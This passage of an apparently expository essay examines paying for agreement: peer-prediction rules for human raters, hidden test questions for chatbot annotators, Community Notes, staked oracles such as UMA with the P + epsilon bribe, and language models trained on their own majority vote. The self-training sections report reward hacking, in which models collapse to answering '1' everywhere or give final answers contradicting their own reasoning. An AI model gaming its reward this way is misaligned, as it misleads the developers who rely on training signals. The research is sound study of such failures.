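Δᵢⱼ = P(i and j together) − P(i) × P(j)

A positive value means two honest raters give this pair of answers to the same item more often than they would by chance. The rule counts every such pair as a match, then subtracts matches across different items as before. In the example with posts, the only positive pairs are "fine" with "fine" and "bad" with "bad", at 0.0324 each, which add up to the same 0.0648.

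Correlated Agreement guarantees that no equilibrium pays raters more than honest reporting does, and that honest reporting pays more than ignoring the item. This guarantee is weaker than the earlier one because a rater who never distinguishes joyful from happy may earn as much as one who does. The company must also know which pairs of labels are positively correlated, or estimate this from many items.

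Raters can still agree on something easier to see than an item's quality, an objection Alice Gao, James Wright and Kevin Leyton-Brown raised in 2016. Suppose 10 per cent of posts contain an exclamation mark, which has nothing to do with abuse, and all raters call exactly those posts "bad". They always agree on shared posts, and across different posts they match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. The multi-task rule pays each of them the difference, 0.18, which is nearly three times what honest raters earn. Dasgupta and Ghosh's proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes that a lazy rater sees nothing that would help raters coordinate.

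All these rules also assume that raters have no *outside stake*, meaning a gain or loss from the verdict apart from the fee for judging. Shnayder and colleagues give the example of someone who misreports a restaurant's quality to send it more business. The assumption is particularly doubtful in votes where people stake money and may also have bet on the result.

### Experiments with paid participants

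*Trick or Treat*, by Gao, Mao and colleagues, reports the first controlled online experiment on whether people paid by peer prediction settle on honesty. The game had 1,988 players, hired through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small tasks. In each round, the players in a group secretly received sweets from the same unknown house. One kind of house gave M&M's 20 per cent of the time and the other kind 70 per cent, and both gave gummy bears otherwise. Each player then claimed to have received one or the other, and was paid according to a table that compared the players' claims. The players couldn't talk, but they could see a summary of earlier claims.

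The researchers tried four payment tables with groups of three or four people, who played 20 or 30 rounds. Each player received a dollar for taking part and a bonus equal to their average reward per round. The results table shows how many games had settled on each kind of behaviour by the end.

| Payment table | Reward if all claim the same | Expected reward if all are honest | Games ending in blind coordination | Games ending in honesty |
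|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching on M&M's pays most | $1.50 or $1.20 | $0.91 | 46% on M&M's | about 5% |
| Both matches pay the same | $1.50 | $0.98 | 36% on gummy bears | under 4% |
| Unanimity is unstable | $0.80 | $0.90 | under 5% | 0 |
| Unanimity pays very little | $0.15 | $0.50 | under 2% | 0 |

The last two tables discouraged identical claims, but they didn't lead any group to honesty. Many players seemed to mix their answers almost at random. A fifth group of participants played alone and received $0.90 a round whatever they claimed. Two-thirds of them told the truth in every round, compared with about 15 per cent of players under the first table and 20 per cent under the third.

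The experiment made flat pay look better than it would in most labelling work. Players needed no effort to see their sweet and report it honestly, whereas a rater on flat pay can save time by not reading the post. The flat-pay group also had nobody to imitate. Gao and colleagues themselves suggest that peer prediction may suit tasks in which honest work takes much more effort than strategic behaviour. Shnayder and colleagues cite another study in which blind coordination didn't appear to be a problem, possibly because the large number of possible answers made it harder for participants to settle on one.

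Paying people to match others' answers works better when those others have a separate reason to be accurate. Lehmann describes an experiment by Ezra Karger and colleagues in which 1,284 people made forecasts. Some earned more for predicting the forecasts of "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records, whom the researchers paid according to actual outcomes. Participants rewarded for matching the superforecasters were significantly more accurate than those with no reward for accuracy, and about as accurate as those scored on outcomes. The result supports using trusted raters as a reference, but it provides little evidence about ordinary raters who are paid to match one another.

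Evidence for the truth serum has a different weakness. Researchers usually tell participants that honesty will maximise their pay without explaining the formula, so any improvement may come from the statement alone. In one experiment that Lehmann reviews, people asked how much of their earnings they would hypothetically donate said 77 per cent, while people who really had to donate gave 44 per cent. When people were told that honesty paid best, the hypothetical figure fell to 47 per cent. In another experiment in the same series, participants received no such assurance and only saw their scores as they went along. They gradually claimed to recognise fewer invented names, which is weak evidence that the scoring itself has an effect.

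*Designing incentives for inexpert raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) compared social and financial incentives for people analysing the content of websites. Workers were more accurate when the researchers combined money with a request to think about how their peers would answer. The other incentives generally had weak effects. One of the more successful treatments used a description of the truth serum, so it has the same ambiguity as the donation experiment. Lehmann concludes that the evidence is too limited to recommend any of these rules for practical use yet.

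### A few known answers and a flat fee

A company can escape uninformative equilibria by checking raters against known answers instead of each other. It mixes a few test items into the work and pays a bonus for getting those right and a flat fee for the rest. As long as raters can't recognise the test items, they have to treat every item as a possible test. Lehmann points out that a proper scoring rule still encourages honest answers even if verification is unlikely. For example, a funder could pay for honest forecasts about ten scientific studies and later repeat only one.

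The choice of test items needs care. If the company in the example tested raters on a random sample of posts, the blind rater would get 90 per cent right and the honest one 80 per cent, so the company would again be paying people not to look at the posts. If half the test posts were bad, the blind rater would score 50 per cent and the honest rater would still score 80.

Suppose one post in 20 is such a test and looking at a post costs two cents' worth of effort. Looking raises the chance of a bonus by 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015 per post, so the bonus must exceed $1.33 to make looking worthwhile. The company can lower the flat fee to offset the bonuses. With fewer tests it needs a larger bonus, and a rater's income then depends more on luck.

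Dasgupta and Ghosh reject random checks because they calculate that enough checking to motivate raters would waste too much effort at scale. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown favour them because peer prediction gives raters a reason to coordinate. If raters earn a flat fee for unchecked items, the checks only have to make it worthwhile to look at each item, whereas if they are paid for agreement, the checks have to outweigh whatever they could gain by coordinating on an irrelevant feature such as an exclamation mark.

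Other researchers have tried to check more raters with each known answer. Naman Goel and Boi Faltings proposed measuring a few workers' accuracy on items with known answers, then using those workers to assess others. Luca de Alfaro and co-authors arranged raters in a hierarchy in which each person shares an item with someone one level above. An expert checks the raters at the top, and each level's answers are used to check the level below. Both designs still compare raters with one another, but each chain of comparisons ends at an answer from outside the crowd.

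### Paying people who compare chatbot answers

Known answers are hard to find when raters choose the better of two chatbot replies, because careful people can disagree. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model an annotator who considers a comparison properly with probability η and otherwise flips a coin. An expert who labels the same comparison agrees with the annotator with probability (1 + cη)/2, where c measures how clear the comparisons are to both of them. If careful annotators and experts would both split 60 to 40 in favour of the same reply, c is only 0.04. An annotator who considers every comparison properly then agrees with the expert 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for one who always flips a coin.

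On three of four preference data sets, a company would need experts to inspect between 100 and 500 comparisons to judge one annotator reasonably well, even under ideal conditions. For an annotator who produces 1,000 comparisons a week, that is 10 to 50 percent of a week's work. A company that could afford that much expert time could hire the experts to do the labelling instead, but it would still need a way to check their work.

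Liu and colleagues propose showing annotators some comparisons twice and checking whether they give the same answer. This allows for differences in taste and needs no expert. If careful annotators change their minds on 5 per cent of repeated items and careless ones answer at random, someone who is careful 80 per cent of the time repeats an answer 86 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent for someone who is always careful. An annotator who always picked the longer reply would be perfectly consistent, so the check could miss the sort of shortcut that also defeats peer prediction.

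In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) keep the method of known answers but use a reward model to select pairs in which people's preferred reply is almost certain. On most of the data sets they tested, the model matched the human label for more than 90 per cent of the tenth of pairs it was most confident about.

Ninety people on the recruitment site Prolific then made nine comparisons each and could earn a bonus worth half their base pay by answering two test questions correctly. For half the participants, the test questions looked like all the others. Those who passed were right on 92.2 per cent of the remaining questions, and those who failed on 81.1 per cent. The other half saw test questions that told them which reply to select, and the gap was smaller, at 90.3 per cent against 83.3. Hidden tests therefore seem better at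 identifying careful people. The experiment had no group without a bonus, so it doesn't show how much the bonus improved anyone's work.

The method also reintroduces some dependence on agreement. The reward model learned from earlier annotators' choices, so if those annotators shared a preference for flattering replies, some "correct" answers may reward the same preference. Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest having human experts filter the selected questions, which would help if the experts judge by a different standard. They also show that annotators have a reason to put in only enough effort to be safe from failing. Adding more test questions therefore improves the company's control much more slowly than one would expect from ordinary statistics.

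Paying a bonus for reaching a pass mark causes a separate problem for peer prediction, whose proofs usually assume that pay rises in proportion to the score. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, find that without that assumption, no existing rule naturally keeps its guarantee unless other strong assumptions hold. The example with posts shows how the guarantee can fail. If raters get a bonus whenever their score from the multi-task rule on a single post isn't negative, an honest rater gets it 80.3 per cent of the time, and a blind rater among honest colleagues 80.8 per cent. Zhang and colleagues propose a new rule for two-answer tasks that gives honest raters at least as good a chance as anyone else of reaching any given score.

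*Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, November 2026) proposed a rule with a similar guarantee for people who rank several replies. It pays them according to Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two people put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If one annotator ranks three replies A, B, C and another ranks them A, C, B, they agree on two pairs and disagree on one, so the score is 1/3. The rule works under several standard models of how rankings vary, and it compares each annotator with only one other, chosen at random.

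Annotators could still get a perfect score by all ranking the replies in the order shown on the screen. Chen and colleagues' stronger result, that honesty beats other shared strategies, covers only strategies that don't depend on how the items are numbered. A company can partly enforce this condition by shuffling the replies separately for each annotator, but they could still all rank by length. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) apply the same family of rules to machines rather than human raters, using peer prediction to evaluate and train language models.

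### Community Notes and agreement across viewpoints

In Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, volunteers write short notes that add context to posts, and other volunteers rate whether the notes are helpful. Newcomers start as raters and must earn enough points before they can write notes themselves. They gain points when their rating matches a note's final status and lose points when it doesn't. The ratings determine both which notes the public sees and which volunteers gain influence.

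Under a simple majority, the largest political group could approve its own notes and collect the points. X instead looks for notes that appeal to people who usually disagree. The basic version of its published method predicts each rating as

μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is the average rating, iᵤ is how generous rater u tends to be, and fᵤ and fₙ are the positions of the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints. The software infers this scale from past ratings rather than from anyone's stated politics. The remaining term, iₙ, is the helpfulness that viewpoint can't explain, and it must be high for the note to appear publicly.

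Suppose 80 raters hold one viewpoint and 20 hold the opposite one. All 80 like the first note and all 20 reject it, so it has 80 per cent approval. A second note has 70 per cent approval in each group, so a majority vote would favour the first. If the two viewpoints sit at −1 and +1, the formula puts approval at 0.5 for the first note and 0.7 for the second after removing the effect of viewpoint, leaving aside adjustments that the real software makes. The second note is therefore more likely to appear.

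The formula also limits blind approval, much as Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule does. A volunteer who marks everything helpful gets a high iᵤ, so their ratings do little to raise any one note. If everyone did the same, μ would rise and no note would stand out.

But the points still reward raters for matching the outcome. A volunteer who wants to write notes has a reason to rate easy cases and to guess what both sides will accept. Many raters also have a political stake in the outcome, and a group could try to rate some notes so that its members appear to hold the opposite viewpoint.

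Agreement between opponents is better evidence than agreement among allies, because opponents are less likely to share a bias. But they can still make the same mistake, and a volunteer who correctly rejects a false note that both sides like will lose points. A correct note on a subject that divides them may never appear, and then the people who rated it helpful gain nothing.

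## Language models rewarded by their own majority vote

A language model can take the place of a group of raters by answering the same question many times. Developers then treat its most common answer as correct and train the model to give that answer more often. This is attractive because ordinary training on maths or science questions needs a trusted answer to each one, and such answers get harder to obtain as models approach expert ability.

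### How the method works

In each round, the model writes many attempts at a question, often 32 or 64. A program extracts the final answer from each attempt and finds the most common one. Attempts that end in that answer receive a reward of 1, and the rest receive 0. The training algorithm then adjusts the model to make the rewarded attempts more likely, and the adjusted model's answers are the votes in the next round.

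The majority vote defines correctness because nothing else indicates which answer is right. It also determines the reward, which is a number in a training program rather than money. The reward plays the same role as funding because a way of answering survives into the next version of the model only if it earns reward. Unlike human raters paid for agreement, the voters are all the same model, so they share its mistakes and can coordinate without communicating.

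### When the vote is right

Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model makes five independent attempts. The majority is right about 68 per cent of the time if each attempt has a 60 per cent chance of being right, but only about 32 per cent if each has a 40 per cent chance. The last row of the table assumes that training then doubles, three times, the odds of the answer the model already favoured.

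| Chance of a correct answer | Model leans right | Model leans wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 60% | 40% |
| Majority of 5 attempts | 68% | 32% |
| Majority of 25 attempts | 85% | 15% |
| One attempt after training | 92% | 8% |

More attempts make the vote steadier without making it more truthful. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, show that if each of m attempts is right with probability ρ, the chance that the vote goes against the model's own leaning is at most

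e^(−2m(ρ − ½)²)

This shrinks as m grows, whether the leaning is right or wrong. They conclude that developers generally can't detect a wrong leaning without outside supervision. The reward doesn't help them detect it either, because with five attempts the average reward starts at 0.70 for both questions in the table, and training pushes it towards 1 for both.

Overall accuracy can still rise. Suppose the model favours the correct answer on seven questions out of ten, at the rates above. Its single attempts are correct 54 per cent of the time at first, and 70 per cent once it always gives its favoured answer.

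In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) call this process sharpening. They trained a small model on 25 maths problems, one at a time, with a related reward for confidence. On 22 of them, training only increased the model's confidence in its initial answer, whether or not that answer was correct.

*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) points out that on questions with many possible answers, the correct answer can win with less than half the votes if the wrong ones are scattered. For example, if 30 per cent of attempts are correct and the rest divide equally among seven mistakes, a large enough vote will almost always pick the correct answer.

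### Early gains

In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models on test questions without showing them the answers. Alibaba's maths model Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 12.9 to 40.2 per cent on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems. On MATH-500, an easier set, it improved from 46.7 to 83.4 per cent, close to what training on the true answers achieved. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, it fell from 29.1 to 27.7 per cent.

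On another competition set, a smaller model's single attempts after training were more than 20 points more accurate than its majority vote had been before. Sharpening the model's answers to each question separately could not have produced that gain, so the model must have carried something over from one question to another. In a stranger case, He and colleagues trained a model on 32 problems for which its majority answer was almost always wrong, and its scores on other maths tests still rose.

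Zuo and colleagues also explain why training can work when the vote is usually wrong. Early in the AIME training, the vote picked the correct answer for only 37 per cent of questions, yet 92 per cent of the individual rewards were right. Suppose the correct answer is 12, three of ten attempts say 15, and the other seven each give a different wrong answer. The vote picks 15, but the other seven attempts still correctly receive zero because they are wrong too. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". Lucky hits make the rewards look better than they are, because training on this question encourages only the three attempts that say 15.

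Some of the gains may have little to do with whether the majority vote is correct. Research cited by He and colleagues attributes early improvement to learning the expected answer format, and other researchers have found that even random rewards can help some models.

### Collapse into a single answer

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) independently developed nearly the same method and ran it for longer. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO, a collection of 17,398 maths problems, and tested it on separate competition problems. At first, accuracy rose about as fast as in a comparison run that used the true answers. It peaked at roughly double the original model's accuracy after 400 to 600 training steps, then fell sharply while the reward jumped. By step 1,200, the model answered every problem with "1", along with a few incoherent words.

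A model that gives the same answer to every question always matches its own majority vote, so it receives the highest possible reward. This is the same uninformative equilibrium that raters reach when they always answer "fine".

A replication shows that a model's final answer can contradict its own reasoning. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a model trained on science questions had to work out how much sugar to dissolve in 100 grams of water. It correctly calculated 68.4 grams, then gave 0 as its final answer. It received full reward because all its other attempts also ended in 0.

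He and colleagues tested whether better settings would prevent the collapse. They compared five rewards based on a model's own agreement or confidence, and varied the number of attempts, the batch size and other settings. Nearly every run eventually got worse. Even with the most stable combination they found, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

Shorter runs fail less often. Wang and colleagues applied the majority-vote method to five small models on six tests, and reported each model's final score rather than its best. Of the 30 runs, 23 ended above the starting score, four ended below it and three collapsed. One of the four fell from 39.5 to 10.9 per cent on a set of maths questions.

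### Why larger training sets are more dangerous

He and colleagues trained the same model for 600 steps on problem sets of different sizes. The model remained stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. This is surprising because more data usually makes a model less likely to learn the wrong thing.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains the pattern as a race. Part of what the model learns concerns one problem only, and that part gets a smaller share of the training as the number of problems grows. Another part shifts all answers in the same direction, such as a general preference for the number 1, and every problem contributes to it. While the model is still unsure of its answers, a small accidental shift of this kind feeds on itself. Once the model is confident about each problem, the shift dies away. A larger set delays that confidence,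 which gives the shift more time to grow. The critical number of problems is roughly

N = ln(1/δ) / (λ²G)

where δ is the size of the accidental shift, λ is how strongly the problems are tied together, and G is larger when the model starts out less certain. Doubling λ therefore cuts the safe number of problems to about a quarter. In one set of simulations, where the model initially gave its preferred answer 62 per cent of the time, the threshold was about 536 problems.

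Ding then trained a small neural network to judge which of two groups of digits had the larger sum. A version built so that nothing could push all its answers the same way never collapsed. When Ding restored a shared push, the collapse returned. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but the theory's predictions for individual cases were right 71 per cent of the time, no better than always predicting collapse.

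An obvious remedy is to reward the model for varying its answers across problems, much as some payment rules for human raters deduct for matches on unrelated items. When Ding tried this, the network stopped giving one answer to everything, but its accuracy still fell to chance because its answers settled into another pattern that had nothing to do with the sums.

### Remedies that use only the model's own answers

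Shafayat and colleagues had the original model vote once on every problem, stored the results and trained against those fixed labels. Training became much more stable, and the model did about as well as with fresh votes. This method adds no outside information, and the original model's mistakes stay in the labels. But the model in training can no longer raise its reward by changing what counts as correct, so answering "1" to every problem would earn very little reward.

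Shafayat and colleagues also tried training on only the third of DAPO where the model's answers agreed with each other most. The model completed three passes without collapsing and reached about the same accuracy as when trained on the whole set with true answers. On a similar third, chosen with the help of true answers, the reward soon levelled off at around 0.9, which probably left little to gain from exploiting it. They warn that the model could still collapse with longer training.

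*Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the collapse to using the same answers both to set the reward and to update the model. Its method still rewards attempts for agreement, but trains the model only on the reasoning before the final answer. The model therefore can't increase its reward simply by making "1" a more likely final answer. The table gives average percentage scores across nine tests of maths, coding and general ability.

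| Model | Before training | Majority vote | Final answer left out of the update | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 24.0 | 32.6 | 35.2 | 35.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 28.0 | 30.9 | 31.2 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.5 | 41.4 | 43.3 | 43.9 |

For runs that collapsed late, Ye and colleagues used the best version of the model from before the collapse, so the majority-vote column shows results as if training had stopped in time. The new method performs nearly as well as training on true answers, without using any. But it still rewards reasoning that leads to a popular wrong answer, so it can't correct an error the model makes consistently.

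Other methods reduce the effect of close votes on training. Wang and colleagues give less weight to questions on which the attempts disagree, and also reuse in training answers the model once gave unanimously. Two of their 30 runs collapsed, compared with three under the plain vote, and the model that had fallen to 10.9 per cent reached 45.3 per cent instead. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) gives positive reward only when the majority is strong. Neither method helps when most attempts agree on a wrong answer, because both treat strong agreement as evidence that the answer is correct.

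### Remedies that add outside information

The least demanding outside check is a small set of problems with known answers, which developers use only to decide when to stop training. Shafayat and colleagues held back 1 per cent of DAPO, or about 174 problems, for this purpose. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test they tried, so stopping at the peak on the small set kept almost all of the gain. Stopping there preserves the best version of the model but doesn't improve it. The check is independent in the sense used earlier because its result never enters the reward.

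Developers can also buy true answers for some of the training problems. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), using true answers for the problems with the most harmful wrong labels substantially reduced collapse. However, the researchers used the true answers to find those labels, which a developer without an answer key could not do. Some runs still tended to collapse when the researchers removed a limit on how far the model could move from its starting point.

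For some tasks, a program can check an answer that nobody knew in advance. Examples from He and colleagues include running code against tests and checking a mathematical proof in Lean, a proof-checking language. The checker applies the same standard however the model changes, and the model gets no reward for agreement between its attempts. Shafayat and colleagues' comparison run gives some idea of the benefit, although its program marked answers against a key. The comparison run kept improving after the self-voting run had peaked, and the best self-voting score was about 75 per cent of the comparison run's final score. Checking by program works only where someone can state exactly what counts as success, and code that passes its tests may still fail on other inputs.

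A model can also check its own answers when checking is much easier than finding the solution. An experiment by He and colleagues tested this on Countdown puzzles, which ask for a calculation that reaches a target number. Around step 200, the model began to exploit its own checking, and the rewards became less accurate. Their accuracy then recovered, while the true success rate kept rising. One model that already followed instructions well improved from just above 60 per cent to more than 80. The reward comes entirely from the model, so the result depends on how reliably it can do the arithmetic.

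Votes from other models provide evidence that the trained model doesn't control. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a small Qwen model gained 4.5 points on MATH-500 when it learned from its own solutions that matched the consensus of other models, compared with 1.5 when it learned from its own majority. The advantage disappeared for a larger model, which gained 8.5 points with the other models' consensus and 9.0 with its own majority. Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, replace the vote with a second model's estimate of how likely each response is. This also works for open-ended requests, which have no short answer to count. The trained models beat their untrained versions in 52.5 to 71.4 per cent of comparisons, though another language model judged them.

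A second model adds more if it makes different mistakes from the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same errors, especially if they are individually accurate or come from the same developer. *Wisdom of the Crowd* (2025), which trains several models on their pooled votes, assumes instead that their biases are independent because the models come from different companies and learned from different data.

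In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of questions, but voting could not identify which one.

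## How token-holder votes decide facts and pay the voters

On a prediction market, people trade contracts that typically pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Some of these markets run on a blockchain, a record that many computers keep jointly, where a program called a smart contract holds the traders' money and pays the winners. The program can't look up who won an election. Every computer on the network must get the same result when it repeats the program's calculations, and an outside website could return different answers at different times, as Kota explains in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026). Somebody therefore has to supply the result, which determines who gets the money.

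An *oracle* is any mechanism that supplies such facts. A company can be the oracle. For example, staff at Kalshi, a regulated American exchange, check each outcome against an agreed source. In a *staked oracle*, people deposit tokens to vote on the facts, and they can lose those tokens if they vote against the result. Anyone can buy tokens and vote, so traders don't have to trust a single company.

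### How UMA settles a question

The staked oracle UMA supplies outcomes for Polymarket, a large prediction market. UMA starts from a written question with instructions for answering it. Someone proposes an answer and puts down a bond, which they lose if the answer turns out to be wrong. Others then have a set time to object, usually between two hours and two days. If nobody does, the answer stands, and the proposer gets the bond back with a reward.

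Anyone who objects must post a bond too, and wins half of the proposer's bond if the objection succeeds. On Polymarket, where the bond is typically $750, a first objection leads only to a new proposal, and a second sends the question to a vote. This may be why only 0.2 per cent of requests reach a vote, according to UMA, although Kota puts the share of disputed proposals at about 1.5 per cent. Since August 2025, only approved parties have been able to propose answers for Polymarket, according to The Block's *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* (2025).

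The vote takes two days. On the first day, each voter submits a scrambled version of their answer, which hides it and prevents them from changing it. On the second day, they reveal the answer. An answer wins if voters use at least 5 million tokens in the vote and at least 65 per cent of all staked tokens support it. If either threshold isn't met, the question moves to the next round.

Token holders who vote for a losing answer or don't vote lose 0.1 per cent of their stake, the tokens they have deposited. This penalty is called *slashing*, and the winning voters share the slashed tokens in proportion to their stakes. Suppose holders of 16 million staked tokens vote "yes", and holders of the other 4 million vote "no" or don't vote. The second group loses 4,000 tokens. Someone with 10,000 staked tokens gains 2.5 by voting "yes" and loses 10 by voting "no".

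UMA's *FAQs* says that majority consensus determines the correct vote and that there is "no single source of truth". The vote is therefore a coupled signal that both defines the right answer and moves money to the people who gave it. A voter who reads the evidence correctly but ends up in the minority counts as wrong and is penalized. In votes on its own governance, however, UMA doesn't slash people who disagree with the majority, so that they can vote according to their opinions.

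Any single vote has little effect on a voter's income. Stakers also earn new tokens, at about 17 per cent a year, however they vote, and it would take roughly 170 wrong or missed votes to cancel a year of these rewards. UMA's *DVM 2.0*, which describes the current voting system, says the designers set the penalty so that someone who got every vote wrong would earn a return of about zero. OpenZeppelin (2022), a security firm that audited the new version, noted that an earlier version's fixed reward for each vote gave malicious users a reason to flood the system with unnecessary questions.

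### From SchellingCoin to Augur and Kleros

Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed paying people to agree on facts in *SchellingCoin* (2014). He drew on the economist Thomas Schelling's idea that people who can't communicate can still coordinate on an answer that stands out. Two prisoners who must pick the same number from a list will probably choose 100000 over numbers like 14237 and 81259. Buterin argued that the truth stands out in the same way on factual questions. Each voter expects the others to report the truth, so they report it too.

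Buterin's main example was the dollar price of ether, Ethereum's currency. Participants would submit scrambled prices and then reveal them, and the system would pay everyone whose answer fell between the 25th and 75th percentiles. This is much the same as paying raters for output agreement. The basic design had no deposits, so a wrong answer cost only the missed reward. Buterin worried that people with a financial stake in the price might nudge their answers in their own favour while staying inside the paid range. One of his remedies was to round the price to two significant digits, which would leave little room for nudging.

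*SoK* (Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark, 2025) traces how prediction markets adopted token-holder votes. Truthcoin, a 2014 design by Paul Sztorc, combined voting with slashing, and Augur followed it closely in 2015. A rival 2014 design from Princeton relied on trusted arbiters. Polymarket, which opened in 2020, calls a vote only when people dispute an outcome.

In Augur, a challenged answer can escalate to token holders, who stake tokens on competing outcomes. Kleros draws a small jury from people who have staked its tokens and lets the losing party appeal to a larger jury. Escalation and appeals bring in more voters and put more money at risk, but the final vote still determines which answer counts as correct.

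### A bribe that costs nothing

Buterin saw from the start that a small bribe could in theory lead voters to report something false, but he dismissed the danger from minor players because they would struggle to persuade everyone else to switch. In early 2015, the computer scientist Andrew Miller found a bribe that didn't require anyone to believe it would work. Buterin described it in *The P + epsilon Attack* (2015).

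Suppose the true answer is "no", and each voter earns a reward P for matching the majority. An attacker who wants the vote to come out as "yes" promises to pay P plus a small extra amount, ε, to everyone who votes "yes", but only if "yes" loses. The table shows what one voter earns.

| Your vote | Most others vote "no" | Most others vote "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| "No" (true) | P | 0 |
| "Yes" (false), without the bribe | 0 | P |
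| "Yes" (false), with the bribe | P + ε | P |

The bribe makes voting "yes" pay more whatever the others do. If everyone follows their own interest, "yes" wins, and the attacker owes nothing because the bribe was payable only if "yes" lost. With 1,000 equal voters and a reward of $10, at most 499 people can be on the losing side, so the attacker would need to show that about $5,000 was available, but would keep the money if "yes" won.

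*Blockchain Bribing Attacks and the Efficacy of Counterincentives* (Karakostas, Kiayias and Zacharias, 2024) studies two other kinds of bribe, aimed at blockchains whose participants stake tokens to confirm transactions. One pays people for following instructions. The other pays only if the attack succeeds, so the person bribed bears the risk of failure. In Miller's version the attacker bears that risk, so even a voter who is certain the attack will fail has a reason to join it.

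### Replies to the bribe

The most practical reply is that real people don't behave like the voters in the table. Some would refuse to lie, and an attacker who isn't sure of winning might have to pay the bribes. Buterin points out that the same bribe works in theory against Bitcoin, because miners earn rewards only for working on the version of the record that wins, yet Bitcoin has survived. That is somewhat reassuring, but this reply relies on voters being honest, which the payments were supposed to make unnecessary.

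Secret voting doesn't stop the bribe either. UMA hides votes during the first day so that voters can't copy one another and dishonest ones can't coordinate. But the attacker pays after the result, when the votes are public, and voters don't need to coordinate if each gains by lying alone. Truthcoin's answer was to keep votes anonymous and encourage double agents, who promise to join an attack and then tell the truth. Kauri's *On Oracles and Schelling Points* explains that Truthcoin's honest voters have a reason to do this because they earn the most when the result is close. This undermines an attacker who relies on promises, but it is less effective against one who pays only on proof of how someone voted.

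Large deposits raise the bribe an attacker must promise. Under Sztorc's rule, minority voters lose more the closer the vote is, up to their entire deposit when the split is nearly 50–50. If each of the 1,000 voters has deposited $1,000, the promised bribe must exceed $1,010, and the attacker needs about $500,000 in reserve. The attack still costs nothing if it succeeds, but few people could credibly promise that much. UMA's 0.1 per cent penalty adds little such protection. In the example with 20 million tokens, voting with the winners rather than against them is worth only 0.125 per cent of a voter's stake.

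Buterin considers two cleverer defences against bribery and finds flaws in both. The first lets each round of voting decide who earned the rewards in the previous round, so an attacker would have to corrupt every later round too. But if the attacker really pays for one corrupt round in the future, voters who expect it have a reason to cooperate with the attacker in all the rounds before it. The second has voters arrange for the lie to lose narrowly, with 51 per cent voting truthfully and 49 per cent collecting the bribe. But each truthful voter could earn more by switching sides, and if enough of them did, the lie would win.

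His preferred reply, in *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff* (2015), is to bring in people outside the vote. He observes that a program receives the same votes whether 20 per cent of voters lie or 80 per cent lie in the other direction, but people who know the facts can tell the two cases apart. Under his proposal, anyone who thinks a vote came out wrong can post a deposit of 50 times the normal reward. The oracle then splits into two copies, each with its own token. Each copy accepts a different answer and punishes the voters who gave the other one. Users choose which copy to keep using.

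If users abandon the false copy, a voter who challenges a false result gains 55 times the normal reward, and one who votes against a true result and challenges it loses 60 times that reward. Buterin shows that, under this condition, honest voting is the only stable outcome. Programs that can't judge the facts could follow whichever token has the higher market price.

The proposal needs enough informed users to care about each split, and Buterin accepts that they could do this only rarely. It also requires an oracle that doesn't control assets from another system, because the oracle must be able to split into two copies. For example, a prediction market that holds $1 million in dollars can't pay the full amount to the winners on both copies.

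### Relying on the token's value

UMA relies mainly on the price of its own token to deter attackers. An attacker would need to own or control many tokens to force a false verdict, and UMA expects their price to collapse once people see that the oracle is corrupt. Withdrawing tokens takes a week, so the attacker couldn't easily sell before the price fell. This loss is part of the *cost of corruption*, which is what an attacker must spend or lose to force a false verdict.

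Suppose the 20 million staked tokens are worth $1 each. An attacker who buys 65 per cent of them has $13 million at risk. The attack must bring in more than $13 million to make a profit if the token price falls to zero, but only more than $3.9 million if the price falls by 30 per cent. UMA's *DVM 2.0 FAQ* concedes that a fall to zero is "probably not entirely true" and that attackers could probably sell their tokens for something. UMA also says an attacker needs 65 per cent of all UMA tokens, but the voting rule counts only staked tokens, so an attack costs less than that figure implies.

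The token's price also protects less well against bribery than against a single buyer. A small holder who takes a bribe keeps the whole payment but has almost no influence on the result. If the verdict lowers the token's value, every holder loses the same amount per token, whether or not they took a bribe. Each voter can therefore gain by accepting, even if all of them would be better off if everyone refused.

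A falling token price weakens the defence even if nobody attacks, because the sums that depend on UMA's verdicts don't fall with it. In *UMA Emissions Reduction #3*, a forum thread about cutting staking rewards, one voter complained that voting was costly and time-consuming and that their stake was losing 66 per cent of its value a year.

### How large the deposits must be

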